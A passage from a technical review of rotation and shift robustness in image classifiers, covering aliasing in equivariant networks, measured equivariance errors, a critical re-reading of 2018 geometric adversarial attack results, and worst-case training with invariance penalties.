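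The textbook remedy is to blur the feature map before subsampling it, which removes rapidly varying patterns. In a neural network, the next nonlinearity can undo the effect. Azulay and Weiss show this with a single bright point in a row of seven pixels. Blurring with weights 1, 4, 6, 4, 1 and keeping every second value gives 0, 4, 4, 0. Moving the point one pixel to the left gives 1, 6, 1, 0. Both rows add up to 8, so a network that sums them gives the same output for both positions. But if the next layer sets every value below 5 to zero, the first row adds up to 0 and the second to 6. In their tests on small photographs, ImageNet networks with such blurring still changed their prediction after about 15% of one-pixel shifts.

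Azulay and Weiss trained a network without strides on CIFAR-10. It was exactly invariant to whole-pixel shifts and about as accurate as its counterpart with strides, at roughly 80%. But every layer of such a network has to process the image at full size, which they consider infeasible for large images. Xu and colleagues designed a way to subsample feature maps that preserves exact equivariance to shifts, and extended it to other groups. Their method handles the transformations in the group, but intermediate angles still need interpolation.

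### Nonlinearities in steerable networks

In theory, a steerable network built for all rotation angles has no gaps between symmetric angles, but in practice its features store only a limited number of angular frequencies, and nonlinearities create new ones.

Suppose a feature responds to orientation α as cos α, which has frequency 1, and the next step squares it. Since cos² α = ½ + ½ cos 2α, the result contains frequency 2. Suppose also that the network does the squaring at three sample angles, 0°, 120° and 240°, which are enough to represent cos α. The squares at those angles are 1, ¼ and ¼, and the only curve through these points with no frequency above 1 is ½ + ½ cos α.

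When the input turns by 60°, the squares become ¼, ¼ and 1, and the curve becomes ½ + ½ cos(α − 240°), so the output turns by 240° instead of 60°. When the input turns by 120°, the output correctly turns by 120°. The layer is equivariant to rotations by the three sampled angles but not to those in between, much like a network built for a finite group.

Five samples would have been enough to get this right at every angle. Franzen and Wand (2021) give the general rule in *Nonlinearities in Steerable SO(2)-Equivariant CNNs*. If the features contain frequencies up to K and the nonlinearity is a polynomial of degree D, the output contains frequencies up to DK, and 2DK + 1 samples preserve exact equivariance. ReLU, the most common nonlinearity, is not a polynomial. It sets negative values to zero, which puts a kink in the curve. The kink contains frequencies with no upper limit, so some error remains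 however many samples the network takes.

That error can be very small. Franzen and Wand turned digits into sets of points, which they could rotate without interpolation, and compared the network's outputs before and after rotation. With ReLU and up to 512 coefficients, the mean relative error was around 0.00001. With polynomials instead of ReLU, it reached the limit of 32-bit precision. The overhead in running time was usually below 20%, so a designer can reduce this error with little extra computation, and the pixel grid remains the harder problem.

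Another solution is a nonlinearity that changes only the size of each feature, not its phase. This is exactly equivariant at every angle but reduces accuracy. On rotated digits, Franzen and Wand's network had a test error of 0.98% with this kind of nonlinearity and 0.69% with sampled ReLU. Taking many more samples hardly changed the error with ReLU, which suggests that average accuracy is not very sensitive to small equivariance errors.

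### How large are the errors?

Zaheer and colleagues measured the errors in complete networks. They took 1,024 test images from each dataset and applied every rotation in the network's group except 0°. They then measured the mean absolute difference between the features of the rotated image and the rotated features of the original, just before the final classification. They also counted how often the predicted label stayed the same, whether or not it was correct. In the table, G-CNN means a network with the group convolutions of Cohen and Welling, and p8 has eight rotations, 45° apart.

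| Network | Images | Group | Mean feature error | Labels unchanged (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G-CNN | rotated digits | p4 | 0.00001 | 100 |
| G-CNN | rotated digits | p8 | 0.021 | 100 |
| G-CNN | CIFAR-10 | p4 | 0.00002 | 100 |
| G-CNN | CIFAR-10 | p8 | 0.023 | 94.7 |
| REViT | CIFAR-10 | p8 | 0.044 | 100 |
| REViT | tissue | p4 | 0.00004 | 100 |
| REViT, strided first layer | tissue | p4 | 0.043 | 99.45 |
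| ordinary transformer | CIFAR-10 | p8 | 0.552 | 81.39 |

The p4 networks are equivariant up to rounding error, unless a stride breaks the symmetry. The p8 networks have equivariance errors about a thousand times larger, which Zaheer and colleagues attribute to interpolation at angles such as 45° and 135°.

The CIFAR-10 result for the p8 G-CNN is worse than it looks, because three of the seven rotations are quarter-turns, where the error should be close to zero. The reported standard deviation of 0.020 is what one would expect if the error were zero at those three angles and 0.040 at the other four, which the network was also designed to handle. If the label changes also occur only at those four angles, about 9% of labels change at each one. Between 9% and 37% of all images then lose their original label at one or more of the four angles, depending on how much the affected images overlap.

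Zaheer and colleagues also tested random rotations from the full circle, combined with random mirror reflections. The label stayed the same in 97.19% of cases for the p4 transformer, 96.11% for p8 and 99.87% for p12, compared with 85.38% for an ordinary transformer. Built-in symmetry is associated with more stable labels here, even outside the group. However, the digits and tissue images already appear in all orientations during training. Even with averages this high, every image could still have some angle that changes its label.

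Gruver and colleagues measure something more local. They rotate the input by a tiny angle, run the network, rotate the output back if it is an image-like feature map, and calculate how fast the result changes:

ℒf(x) = d/dt [ρ₂(g_t)⁻¹ f(ρ₁(g_t) x)] at t = 0,

where g_t is rotation by t, and ρ₁ and ρ₂ describe how it acts on the input and the output. This is the Lie derivative, and it is zero if f is equivariant. For class scores there is nothing to rotate back, so it is the slope of the scores as the image starts to turn. Squaring it, dividing by the number of outputs and averaging over images gives the local equivariance error.

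The chain rule splits the Lie derivative into one contribution per layer, each multiplied by how much the later layers amplify it. In ordinary CNNs, much of the error for shifts came from strides and pointwise nonlinearities. In ResNet-50, one such network, each layer's share of the error was almost the same for rotation and scaling as for shifts, which supports the idea that aliasing is the common cause.

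Among 410 pretrained image classifiers, the more accurate ones tended to have lower equivariance errors, and CNNs did no better than transformers of the same accuracy. Larger models, more data and better training reduced the equivariance error for shifts by more than blurring before strides did. Gruver and colleagues fine-tuned a large pretrained transformer on rotated digits and reached a test error of 1.14%, compared with 2.28% for the original p4 network and 0.68% for the best steerable network. So training can produce a good deal of equivariance without built-in symmetry. This equivariance carries over imperfectly to unfamiliar images, as the equivariance errors were larger on medical images than on ImageNet photographs.

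The measure describes the slope only at the starting image, which limits its use for worst-case robustness. A network can have a gentle slope at 0° and a steep one at 17°, and a guarantee in the style of GeoRobust requires the steepest slope anywhere in the range.

### From a small error to a changed label

Suppose the last layer computes each class's score as a weighted sum of 64 features. Let y be the correct class, j its closest rival, w_y and w_j their weights, and e_i the amount by which feature i deviates from its ideal value after a rotation. The margin then changes by

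Σ_i (w_{y,i} − w_{j,i}) e_i.

If each of the 64 features deviates by 0.02 and the weights of the two classes differ by 0.5 on every feature, the margin changes by at most 64 × 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.64. An image with a margin of 2 therefore keeps its label, while one with a margin of 0.3 may lose it. If the signs of the deviations are random, most of them cancel and the typical change is only about 0.08. But an attacker who can choose among hundreds of rotations and shifts can look for one where the deviations add up.

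The mean also doesn't show how the error is distributed across images. If nineteen images have no error and one has an error of 0.4, the mean is still 0.02. In the table above, the p8 transformer had nearly twice the feature error of the p8 G-CNN on CIFAR-10, yet none of its labels changed, while more than 5% of the G-CNN's labels did. Features in different networks have different scales and feed into different weights, so feature error alone is not enough to rank networks by robustness.

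At angles between the group's rotations, the error may be large from the start. A p4 network with zero equivariance error for 90° rotations can still compute entirely different features for an upright image and the same image turned by 20°, because its design relates the turned image only to the versions at 110°, 200° and 290°.

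## What did the 2018 attacks with rotations, shifts and warps find?

In the experiments by Dumont and colleagues, equivariant networks resisted rotations and shifts better on average, with one clear exception. The results provide little evidence about the worst case and don't show that built-in rotation symmetry caused the improvement. Researchers still cite the experiments as evidence that this symmetry protects against geometric attacks. *Adversarial Examples* (2018), a survey, credits equivariant networks with a significant gain against small rotations and shifts and a marginal gain against local distortions. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) repeats that they are "significantly less vulnerable" to such attacks.

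### The networks and the attacks

On MNIST, Dumont and colleagues compared an ordinary seven-layer CNN with three equivariant networks: a group-equivariant CNN (G-CNN), a Harmonic Network (H-Net) and a Deep Rotation Equivariant Network (DREN), which, like the G-CNN, is based on quarter-turns. Each network had about 34,000 weights. On CIFAR-10, they compared a 44-layer ResNet with its group-equivariant version, the G-ResNet, each with 2.6 million weights. They could not get competitive accuracy from H-Nets on CIFAR-10.

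On ImageNet they used two pre-trained 18-layer networks, an ordinary ResNet and an Oriented Response Network called OR-ResNet. They report 1.4 million weights for each. This is probably a misprint, because a copy of the OR-ResNet documentation on Ecosyste.ms lists the same error rates with 11.7 and 11.4 million weights.

Some of the G-ResNet's advantage could come from extra computation, since networks with the same number of weights can differ in how much they compute. The G-ResNet follows Cohen and Welling's CIFAR-10 design, in which every p4m filter produces eight feature maps. With the same number of filters as an ordinary network, a layer would have about eight times as many weights. To keep the number of weights about the same, Cohen and Welling divide the number of filters by roughly √8, which reduces 32 filters in the first stage to 11. Those 11 filters still produce 88 maps, compared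 with 32 in the ordinary network, so a layer in that stage does about 88²/32² ≈ 7.6 times as many multiplications.

The attacks rotated images by up to 10° in either direction, in steps of 1°, and shifted them by up to 3 pixels along each axis. Engstrom and colleagues used a range of angles three times as wide. Their shifts were the same size on CIFAR-10 but far larger on ImageNet, where 3 pixels is about 1% of the image width. Dumont and colleagues also transformed the ImageNet images at 256 pixels and then cropped them to 224, which removed most of the empty corners left by rotation.

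For every equivariant network in the study except the H-Net, all these angles other than 0° fall between the network's symmetric angles. In theory, none of them should affect the H-Net.

### Rotations and shifts

The attack success rate is the share of attacks on an image that fool the network, averaged over the images that the network classifies correctly before any attack. The table gives these rates in percent, next to the ordinary test error. The last column is for a smooth warp of the image.

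| Images | Network | Test error | Rotation and shift | Rotation only | Shift only | Warp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | CNN | 0.68 | 6.2 | 1.2 | 2.6 | 92.6 |
| MNIST | H-Net | 0.69 | 20.5 | 4.8 | 17.6 | 77.7 |
| MNIST | G-CNN | 0.55 | 3.4 | 0.9 | 1.4 | 87.1 |
| MNIST | DREN | 0.51 | 1.3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 91.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet | 8.9 | 88.4 | 77.9 | 88.8 | 83.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | G-ResNet | 6.1 | 70.1 | 52.1 | 66.5 | 83.1 |
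| ImageNet | ResNet | 30.6 | 6.8 | 6.5 | 3.4 | – |
| ImageNet | OR-ResNet | 28.9 | 5.7 | 5.4 | 4.3 | – |

Leaving aside the H-Net, every equivariant network did better than its ordinary counterpart against rotations, alone or combined with shifts. The combined attack's success rate was lower by almost half for the MNIST G-CNN, by a fifth for the G-ResNet and by a sixth for the OR-ResNet.

Rotation symmetry does not obviously explain this pattern. All the networks are convolutional, so the equivariant ones have no additional symmetry under shifts. Yet the G-CNN reduced the success rate of shifts on MNIST by 46%, and that of rotations by only 25%. On ImageNet, shifts fooled the equivariant network more often than the ordinary one. The G-CNN and the DREN both rely on quarter-turns, but the combined attack succeeded 2.6 times as often on the G-CNN, a larger ratio than that between the ordinary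 CNN and the G-CNN. Dumont and colleagues suggest that the DREN uses each rotated filter more intensively.

A simpler explanation is that networks that generalise better are harder to fool with any small change, so symmetry may well help mainly by making the network more accurate in general. On all three datasets, ranking the networks by test error gives the same order as ranking them by the success of the combined attack. This evidence is weak, because the test errors of the CNN and the H-Net differ by only one test digit in 10,000. Dumont and colleagues report no repeated training runs, so a gap as small as 1.2% against 0.9% could be due to chance.

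The H-Net did worst, although it has the strongest symmetry in theory. Small rotations fooled it four times as often as they fooled the ordinary CNN, and small shifts nearly seven times as often. Dumont and colleagues note that the DREN's designers had seen similar weaknesses. Rotation attacks would never succeed against an exactly invariant network, so at least in this implementation, the symmetry was far from exact or did not carry through to the final label.

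Dumont and colleagues also measured the correlation between attack success and the size of the rotation angle. On MNIST it was 0.28 for the CNN, 0.18 for the G-CNN, 0.12 for the H-Net and 0.10 for the DREN. A low correlation doesn't imply robustness, because a network that fails equally often at every angle has a correlation of zero. On CIFAR-10 the equivariant network instead had the higher correlation, with 0.33 for the G-ResNet and 0.07 for the ResNet. On ImageNet both values were close to 0.05.

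The one-step gradient attack and DeepFool, which both change pixel values, fooled the classifiers completely in almost every case, whether or not the classifiers had built-in symmetry.

### Warps

Xiao and colleagues' warp attack, stAdv, gives each pixel of the new image a displacement (Δu, Δv) that points to the place in the original where the pixel gets its value. A CIFAR-10 image has 1,024 pixels, so the attacker controls 2,048 numbers instead of the three that define a rotation and shift.

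The displacements are usually fractions of a pixel, so the attack computes each new value by bilinear interpolation from the four nearest original pixels:

x_adv = Σ_q x_q (1 − |u − u_q|)(1 − |v − v_q|),

where (u, v) is the source location and q runs over the four neighbours. Suppose a pixel of brightness 200 sits to the left of one with brightness 100. Moving the source location 0.3 pixels to the right gives 0.7 × 200 + 0.3 × 100 = 170. In a uniform area the same displacement would change nothing, which helps explain why Xiao and colleagues found the largest displacements near the edges of objects.

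In the objective that the attack minimises, L_adv + τ L_flow, the first term is the highest score among the other classes minus the score of the label the attacker wants, and it stops at zero once the wanted label is ahead. For each pair of neighbouring pixels p and q, the second term adds

√((Δu_p − Δu_q)² + (Δv_p − Δv_q)²).

Interpolation makes the warped image differentiable, so a standard gradient-based optimiser can do the search. The changes are hard to see. Xiao and colleagues showed people a warped photograph beside its original for two seconds and asked which looked more realistic. People chose the warped one in 47% of trials, where 50% would mean they could not tell the difference.

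Rotation symmetry might help against smooth warps because, around any one point, a smooth warp is approximately a shift combined with a small linear distortion, and part of that distortion is a rotation. The attacker can still use the other three parts, which are a uniform scaling and two kinds of stretching, against a network that handles local rotations well. The local rotations are also probably only a few degrees, which quarter-turn symmetry doesn't cover.

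An H-Net does cover small angles. Suppose two neighbouring patches produce equal responses of size 1 with rotation order 1, and a warp turns one patch by 5° and the other by −5°. Their phases move apart by 10°, and because the patches no longer turn together, the size of the summed response falls slightly, from 2 to 2 cos 5° ≈ 1.99. Some sensitivity to relative rotation is necessary, because a useful network has to detect large differences in orientation between the parts of an object.

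The results partly fit this account. On MNIST, the warp succeeded in 92.6% of attempts on the ordinary CNN, 87.1% on the G-CNN and 77.7% on the H-Net. Dumont and colleagues suggest that the H-Net's symmetry under local rotations by any angle may explain its lower rate. On CIFAR-10, the warp succeeded about as often on the G-ResNet (83.1%) as on the ResNet (83.4%).

The H-Net's lower figure may also be due to the gradient search working less well on this network. Shifting the whole image adds nothing to L_flow, and the H-Net misclassified 17.6% of shifted digits, so it could be fooled with little or no L_flow penalty, though not necessarily into the label the attacker wanted. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing defences, recommends at least one attack without gradients to rule out this explanation, and Dumont and colleagues report none for warps.

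The guide also advises against reporting success rates for attacks with no fixed limit on the size of the change, and recommends reporting how much distortion the attack needed. stAdv is such an attack because τ penalizes large warps but doesn't forbid them. Xiao and colleagues used τ = 0.05 and succeeded in 98.8% to 100% of attempts on ordinary networks. Dumont and colleagues used τ = 0.10, a heavier penalty, which probably accounts for some of their lower rates.

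Distortion can differ widely between cases with the same success rate. When Xiao and colleagues tuned τ to keep the warps small, the average displacement was about 19 times as large on MNIST as on CIFAR-10, although the attack almost always succeeds on both. The G-ResNet might likewise need larger or smaller warps than the ResNet, but Dumont and colleagues report no displacement sizes that would show this.

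### From attack success to a worst-case ceiling

An attack success rate is an average over attacks, whereas an attacker needs only one success per image. It does set a limit on the worst case, however. Let s_i be the share of attacks that fool the network on image i, among the images it classifies correctly at first, and let V be the share of those images that survive every attack. Surviving images have s_i = 0 and the others have s_i of at most 1, so

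attack success rate = average of s_i ≤ 1 − V, and therefore V ≤ 1 − attack success rate.

On CIFAR-10, under combined rotations and shifts, the G-ResNet still correctly classifies at most 29.9% of its initially correct images across every attack, compared with at most 11.6% for the ResNet. As shares of all test images, these upper bounds are 28.1% and 10.6%. An attacker limited to rotations of 10° and shifts of 3 pixels could therefore make the G-ResNet fail on more than 70% of the test set.

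The network with the higher ceiling on worst-case accuracy is not necessarily more robust. Consider only the images that each network classifies correctly before any attack, and suppose that 70.1% of the attacks on each image succeed against the G-ResNet, while against the ResNet all attacks succeed on 88.4% of images and none succeed on the rest. Both success rates would match the published ones, but worst-case accuracy on these images would be zero for the G-ResNet and 11.6% for the ResNet.

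Like average accuracy, a low success rate gives only a weak lower limit on V, which is 1 − m × the success rate for m attacks. The rotation-only attack on MNIST uses 21 angles, including 0°. Between 75% and 98.8% of the initially correct digits survive every rotation on the CNN, and between 81% and 99.1% on the G-CNN. These ranges overlap almost completely, so the data don't establish which network has the better worst case. The combined attack has far more than 21 versions of each digit, so its lower limit is zero.

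The warp results have the same problem. Dumont and colleagues attacked each image once for every possible wrong label, so an image from a set of ten classes was attacked nine times. An attacker who wants any wrong label needs only one of the nine attempts to work. With a success rate of 83% per attempt, the attacks could have fooled the network on every image, with an average of seven and a half wrong labels reached per image.

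*New CleverHans Feature* (Goodfellow, 2018) gives an extreme example of how separate error rates for each attack can understate an attacker's success. If there are n images and n attacks, and each attack fools the network on a different image, the error rate under every attack is only 1/n. But an attacker who picks the best attack for each image succeeds on all of them. Goodfellow proposes running every attack on each image and counting the image as misclassified if any attack works, which is how grid accuracy treats rotations and shifts. Dumont and colleagues could have calculated this from the predictions they already had. They plotted how the success rate varies between images and found a strong asymmetry for the CIFAR-10 ResNet that was less pronounced for the G-ResNet, but they don't report the share of images classified correctly under every attack.

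### Are the CIFAR-10 figures plausible?

The study's most impressive gap, 88.4% against 70.1%, is on CIFAR-10, but the rates behind it are suspiciously high. Shifts of up to 3 pixels reportedly fool an ordinary ResNet in 88.8% of attempts.

Engstrom and colleagues tested random shifts over the same range. The fairest comparison is with their ResNet trained without random cropping, since cropping trains a network to tolerate shifts. The ResNet of Dumont and colleagues was probably trained without it too. Its error is 8.9%. Cohen and Welling report 9.45% for this design when it is trained without shifted and mirrored images, and 5.61% when it is trained with them.

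The network trained without crops was correct on 90.34% of untouched images and 81.95% of randomly shifted ones, so it failed on 18.05% of the shifted images. Random shifts therefore fooled it on at most 18.05/90.34, or 20%, of the images it had first classified correctly. Dumont and colleagues' figure is more than four times as high. It also exceeds Engstrom and colleagues' worst case, in which an attacker who could choose from 25 shifts fooled this network on 49% of those images.

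The rotation figures are also hard to reconcile. By the same calculation, random rotations of up to 30° succeed at most 34% of the time on the network trained without crops, whereas Dumont and colleagues report 77.9% for rotations of up to 10°. Differences in network design seem unlikely to explain gaps of this size. On MNIST the two studies are much closer. For shifts, the calculation gives at most 1.4% on an ordinary network, and Dumont and colleagues report 2.6% on a much smaller one.

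A preprocessing mistake could explain these high rates, though this is an inference that nothing in the paper confirms. The public code for these networks, which Dumont and colleagues used, trains on a preprocessed copy of CIFAR-10 that it creates and saves on the first run (tscohen, *G-CNN Experiments*). If the rotated and shifted images did not go through the same preprocessing, the network would have received inputs unlike its training data and might have given most of them the same label. Images that belong to that class would then be classified correctly under nearly every attack, and images of the other nine classes would be misclassified. Because the ten classes are equally large, the attacks would succeed about 90% of the time, close to the reported 88.8% for shifts and 88.4% for the combined attack.

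This explanation also fits the weak correlation with the angle, 0.07 for the ResNet, since it implies that any altered image would fail, however small the rotation. It also fits the finding that adding rotations to the shifts did not raise the success rate, although on MNIST the combined attack was much stronger than either part. It fits the 77.9% for rotations alone less well. The way the empty borders were filled is probably not the cause, because Dumont and colleagues tried both black pixels and repeated edge pixels and found no significant difference.

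If there was such a mismatch, the gap between the two CIFAR-10 networks would mostly reflect how each responds to badly prepared images, and the ceilings of 29.9% and 11.6% would be due to the faulty test rather than the networks. The remaining evidence for a benefit would be the MNIST results, where the H-Net's result contradicts it, and a difference of about one percentage point on ImageNet.

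## Does built-in symmetry hold up against the worst small rotation and shift?

Networks with built-in rotation symmetry resist the worst small rotation and shift a little better than an ordinary network, but they still fail on most images unless they are also trained on rotated images. Yang, Wang and Heinze-Deml (2019) provide the main evidence in *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness*. They ran the 775-point grid attack on three specialised designs and an ordinary ResNet-32, training each with and without random rotations, so the effects of architecture and training can be compared.

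### Three designs under the grid

The tests used CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a set of digits from photographs of house numbers. The networks tested included G-ResNet44, which has 44 layers and uses p4m convolutions. The Equivariant Transformer Network (ETN) resamples the image into coordinates such as polar ones, in which a rotation about the centre becomes a shift that ordinary convolutions can follow. It then estimates and undoes the rotation. The spatial transformer network (STN) also estimates and undoes the motion, but has to learn how from examples. Yang and colleagues could not get the ETN or the STN above 86% accuracy on untouched CIFAR-10 images, so they report only SVHN results for them.

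Standard training included mirrored images and random shifts of up to 4 pixels. The table shows percent accuracy on untouched images (clean) and under the grid attack.

| Images | Network | Clean | Grid | Clean, rotations in training | Grid, rotations in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-32 | 92.11 | 9.52 | 89.93 | 58.29 |
| CIFAR-10 | G-ResNet44 | 93.39 | 16.85 | 93.08 | 71.64 |
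| SVHN | ResNet-32 | 95.48 | 18.85 | 93.97 | 82.60 |
| SVHN | G-ResNet44 | 96.07 | 25.12 | 95.05 | 84.90 |
| SVHN | ETN | 95.53 | 13.15 | 95.57 | 84.21 |
| SVHN | STN | 95.61 | 36.68 | 95.55 | 79.28 |

Within 30° of upright, the p4m guarantee covers only 0°, so the G-ResNet's 16.85% does not contradict the theory. The ETN's result is more surprising because its design should be equivariant to rotation by any angle, yet without rotated training images it did worse than the ordinary network, possibly because a shift moves the centre of rotation and distorts the polar image. The ranking doesn't follow the strength of the built-in symmetry, since the STN, which has none for rotation, did best of the four on SVHN without rotated training images and worst with them.

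### Architecture or augmentation?

Rotation augmentation raised grid accuracy much more than switching from the ResNet to the G-ResNet did. On CIFAR-10, augmentation added 48.8 points for the ResNet and 54.8 for the G-ResNet, while switching networks added 7.3 points without augmentation and 13.4 with it. On SVHN, augmentation added about 60 points for either network, while switching added 6.3 points without augmentation and 2.3 with it. Because the gain from switching was larger with augmentation on CIFAR-10 but smaller on SVHN, it is unclear whether augmentation and the G-ResNet architecture reinforce each other.

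Higher clean accuracy explains only a small part of the G-ResNet's lead on CIFAR-10. With augmentation, the G-ResNet stayed correct across the whole grid of rotations and shifts for 77% of the images it had classified correctly before the attack, compared with 65% for the ResNet.

The 7.3-point gap without augmentation is about as large as the gap between this ordinary ResNet and the one Engstrom and colleagues tested, which scored 2.80%. The 7.3-point gap is probably real, because repeated runs within one laboratory vary much less, with a standard error of 0.66 points over five runs of the ResNet-32. But it is small compared with the effect of details seldom discussed in papers.

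The networks also differ in more than symmetry. The G-ResNet44 has twelve more layers, and p4m networks do more computation per weight. Dumont and colleagues matched depth and number of weights, but their results for birds cast further doubt on their suspiciously high CIFAR-10 attack success rates. For the ordinary ResNet, birds were the only class in which every image had an attack success rate below 20%. Dumont and colleagues conclude that the network had learned nearly invariant features for birds alone. The suspected preprocessing mistake would produce the same pattern if the network labeled most altered images "bird".

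*Benefit of Structured Representations* (Hölzl, Rueckert and Kaissis, 2026) separates the effects of architecture and augmentation more cleanly, though only for accuracy on unrotated images. It gave ConvNeXt, a modern CNN, exact quarter-turn symmetry while keeping its depth and the size of its features. Trained from scratch on nine datasets, the symmetric version was on average 10.3 points more accurate than the ordinary one, with a sixth of the weights. Adding random quarter-turns to the ordinary version's training lowered its accuracy by 7.7 points. The advantage of symmetry shrank as the datasets grew, and after pretraining on ImageNet the ordinary version led by 2.8 points.

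Built-in symmetry seems to help a network learn more from a limited number of images, even when the test images are all upright. That could explain much of the G-ResNet's lead at angles outside its group. Hölzl and colleagues found that their most accurate version had a last layer that could still use orientation, so its output was not guaranteed to be invariant. Making the output exactly invariant lowered accuracy by 5 points.

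When the test rotations belong to the network's symmetry group, building in the symmetry can work better than training on rotated images. *GC-LIF* (2026) compares conventional networks on CIFAR-10 by their average accuracy over all the versions of an image in a group. A group-equivariant CNN that had seen no rotated images did better than an ordinary CNN that had. *Rotation Equivariant Mamba for Vision Tasks* (2026) reports a similar result for a newer type of network on 100 ImageNet classes. After training with rotations of up to 180°, the ordinary version's accuracy still ranged from 85.0% to 86.5% over the four quarter-turn positions, while the equivariant version's stayed between 88.4% and 88.6% whatever the augmentation. The ordinary network did better in Yang and colleagues' test, where the angles fall between the quarter-turns. It scored 58.29% after training on rotated images, compared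 with 16.85% for the equivariant network trained without them.

### Training for the worst case

Random augmentation trains the network on one random rotation and shift of each image at a time. Worst-of-10 training, which Yang and colleagues took from Engstrom and colleagues, draws ten random rotations and shifts of each image at every step and trains on the version with the highest loss. An alternative is to search for a difficult version by taking five gradient steps from a random starting point.

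Yang and colleagues then add a penalty for changing the prediction when the image moves. Write f(X) for the network's output on image X, Y for the correct label, ℓ for the classification loss and G_X for the permitted versions of X. The network minimises either

E[ℓ(f(X), Y) + λ R(f, X, Y)]

or the worst-case form,

E[max over x′ in G_X of ℓ(f(x′), Y) + λ R(f, X, Y)],

where E is the average over the data, R is the penalty and λ sets its weight. One choice of R is the largest squared distance between the class scores for X and for any permitted version x′. Another is the largest Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the class probabilities, Σ_c p′_c ln(p′_c / p_c), where p belongs to the original and p′ to the moved version.

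Suppose there are two classes, and the network gives the correct one a probability of 0.9 on the original image and 0.6 on a rotated copy. It classifies both images correctly, but the KL divergence is 0.6 ln(0.6/0.9) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.1) ≈ 0.31, so the penalty pushes the two predictions together before the rotation causes an error.

The table compares ways of training the ordinary ResNet-32, with the G-ResNet44 in the last row.

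| Training | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 grid | SVHN clean | SVHN grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| random rotations and shifts | 89.93 | 58.29 | 93.97 | 82.60 |
| the same, with KL penalty | 89.43 | 73.32 | 96.23 | 90.92 |
| worst of 10 | 91.78 | 70.97 | 96.03 | 90.35 |
| worst of 10, with squared-distance penalty | 90.53 | 77.06 | 96.53 | 92.55 |
| gradient search, with KL penalty | 89.82 | 78.79 | 96.14 | 92.42 |
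| G-ResNet44, random rotations | 93.08 | 71.64 | 95.05 | 84.90 |

(These are the published figures. An earlier preprint gives 71.17% for worst-of-10 training on CIFAR-10 and 78.93% for the best penalty.)

Training on the worst of 10 random rotations and shifts of each image brought the ordinary network level with the G-ResNet on CIFAR-10 and put it about 5 points ahead on SVHN. Adding a KL penalty on randomly transformed images, without searching for difficult ones, gained 15 points on CIFAR-10, slightly more than changing the architecture did. The best network trained with a penalty was 7 points more accurate than the G-ResNet on the worst rotation and shift in the grid, but 3 points less accurate on clean images.

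This comparison favours the ordinary network in two ways. Yang and colleagues chose λ using grid accuracy on the test images, which inflates the penalised networks' scores. The bias is probably small, because a wide range of λ values beat training without a penalty. The larger problem is that the equivariant networks were trained with only random rotations, without worst-of-10 training or a penalty. The table shows that good training can make up for missing symmetry, but not whether symmetry would still help a network trained that way.

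More searching during training brings diminishing returns. In the preprint by Yang and colleagues, with one of the penalties, raising the number of draws from 10 to 20 increased grid accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 75.90% to 76.78%, but training took about three times as long. Training with gradient search produced the best network in the table, even though gradient search is a weak attack. One penalised network scored 88.15% against gradient search and 77.72% against the grid. Perhaps training needs only a steady supply of fairly difficult versions of each image, while an attack must find a version that the network misclassifies.

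### Why the worst-case loss favours invariance

Yang and colleagues also prove that any classifier that minimises the worst-case loss is invariant to the permitted motions, provided the functions available to training include all the invariant ones. They divide all images into separate sets, each containing the slightly moved versions of one image that occur in the data, and call a function invariant if its output is constant on every set. In the same theorem, they show that if R is zero only for invariant functions, minimising the ordinary loss subject to R = 0 gives a minimiser of the worst-case loss.

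The proof replaces all the network's outputs on a set with its best output on that set. Suppose a set contains three versions of a cat photograph, to which the network gives cat probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4. The worst-case loss is −ln 0.4 ≈ 0.92. A function that gave 0.9 to all three would have a worst-case loss of −ln 0.9 ≈ 0.11, so the original function was not optimal. When labels are noisy, the same argument uses the output with the lowest average loss on the set. This output must be unique, because otherwise two outputs with equal losses could both be optimal.

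The assumption that the sets are separate matters because it lets a 6 and a 9 have different labels. If every image had to keep its label under any rotation of up to 30°, a chain of such rotations would force the same label on every rotation of the image. With separate sets, the chain stops at the edge of the set. But the training algorithm isn't given an image's position in its set, so it searches 30° either way from every image. This search can go outside the set, so the algorithm minimises an upper bound on the loss in the theorem.

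The theorem also assumes that each pixel image corresponds to exactly one continuous image, so that a rotation loses no information. It concerns the true average loss, not the loss on a finite training set. A network invariant over the whole grid would have equal clean and grid accuracy, but real networks are far from this. The best one in the table had 89.82% clean accuracy and 78.79% grid accuracy on CIFAR-10.

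According to a second theorem, a classifier can be robust to these motions without losing clean accuracy. If the label depends only on which set an image belongs to, the minimiser of the worst-case loss also minimises the ordinary loss. If, in addition, all versions in each set occur in the data and the loss is injective, every minimiser of the ordinary loss is invariant too. On SVHN, where house numbers naturally appear at various slants, the penalised networks were more accurate on clean images than the standard one, at up to 96.53% against 95.48%. On CIFAR-10, they lost about 2 points, which doesn't contradict the theorem because it doesn't cover finite training sets.

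### Undoing the motion first

Since spatial transformers are hard to train, Yang and colleagues also built one in two stages. They trained one ResNet-32 to predict an image's rotation and shift, using transformed images with known rotations and shifts. For the classifier, they used the ResNet-32 they had already trained with random rotations. At test time, the first network predicts the rotation and shift, the system corrects for them, and the second network classifies the result.

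The study tested two ways to make the correction. Suppose the attacker rotates an image by 20° and the first network predicts 17°. One method subtracts the prediction from the true angle and rotates the original image by the remaining 3°. On CIFAR-10, its grid accuracy was 83.05% with black borders and 84.31% with reflected borders, higher than any other figure in the study. The other method rotates the attacked image back by 17°, and its grid accuracy was only 44.88% with black borders and 42.84% with reflected borders.

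A deployed system can use only the second method, because it receives the image after the attack and has neither the original nor the angle the attacker used. Rotating the attacked image back interpolates it a second time and does not recover content that the attack pushed out of the frame.

The usable version does worse than no correction. Without correction, the same classifier scored 58.29% on the attacked CIFAR-10 images and 82.60% on the attacked SVHN images. With correction and black borders, its SVHN accuracy fell to 64.91%. The unusable version's high scores suggest that the first network estimated the motion well and that most of the loss came from resampling. A classifier trained on twice-resampled images might do better, but this one was trained only on images resampled once.

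### A finer grid

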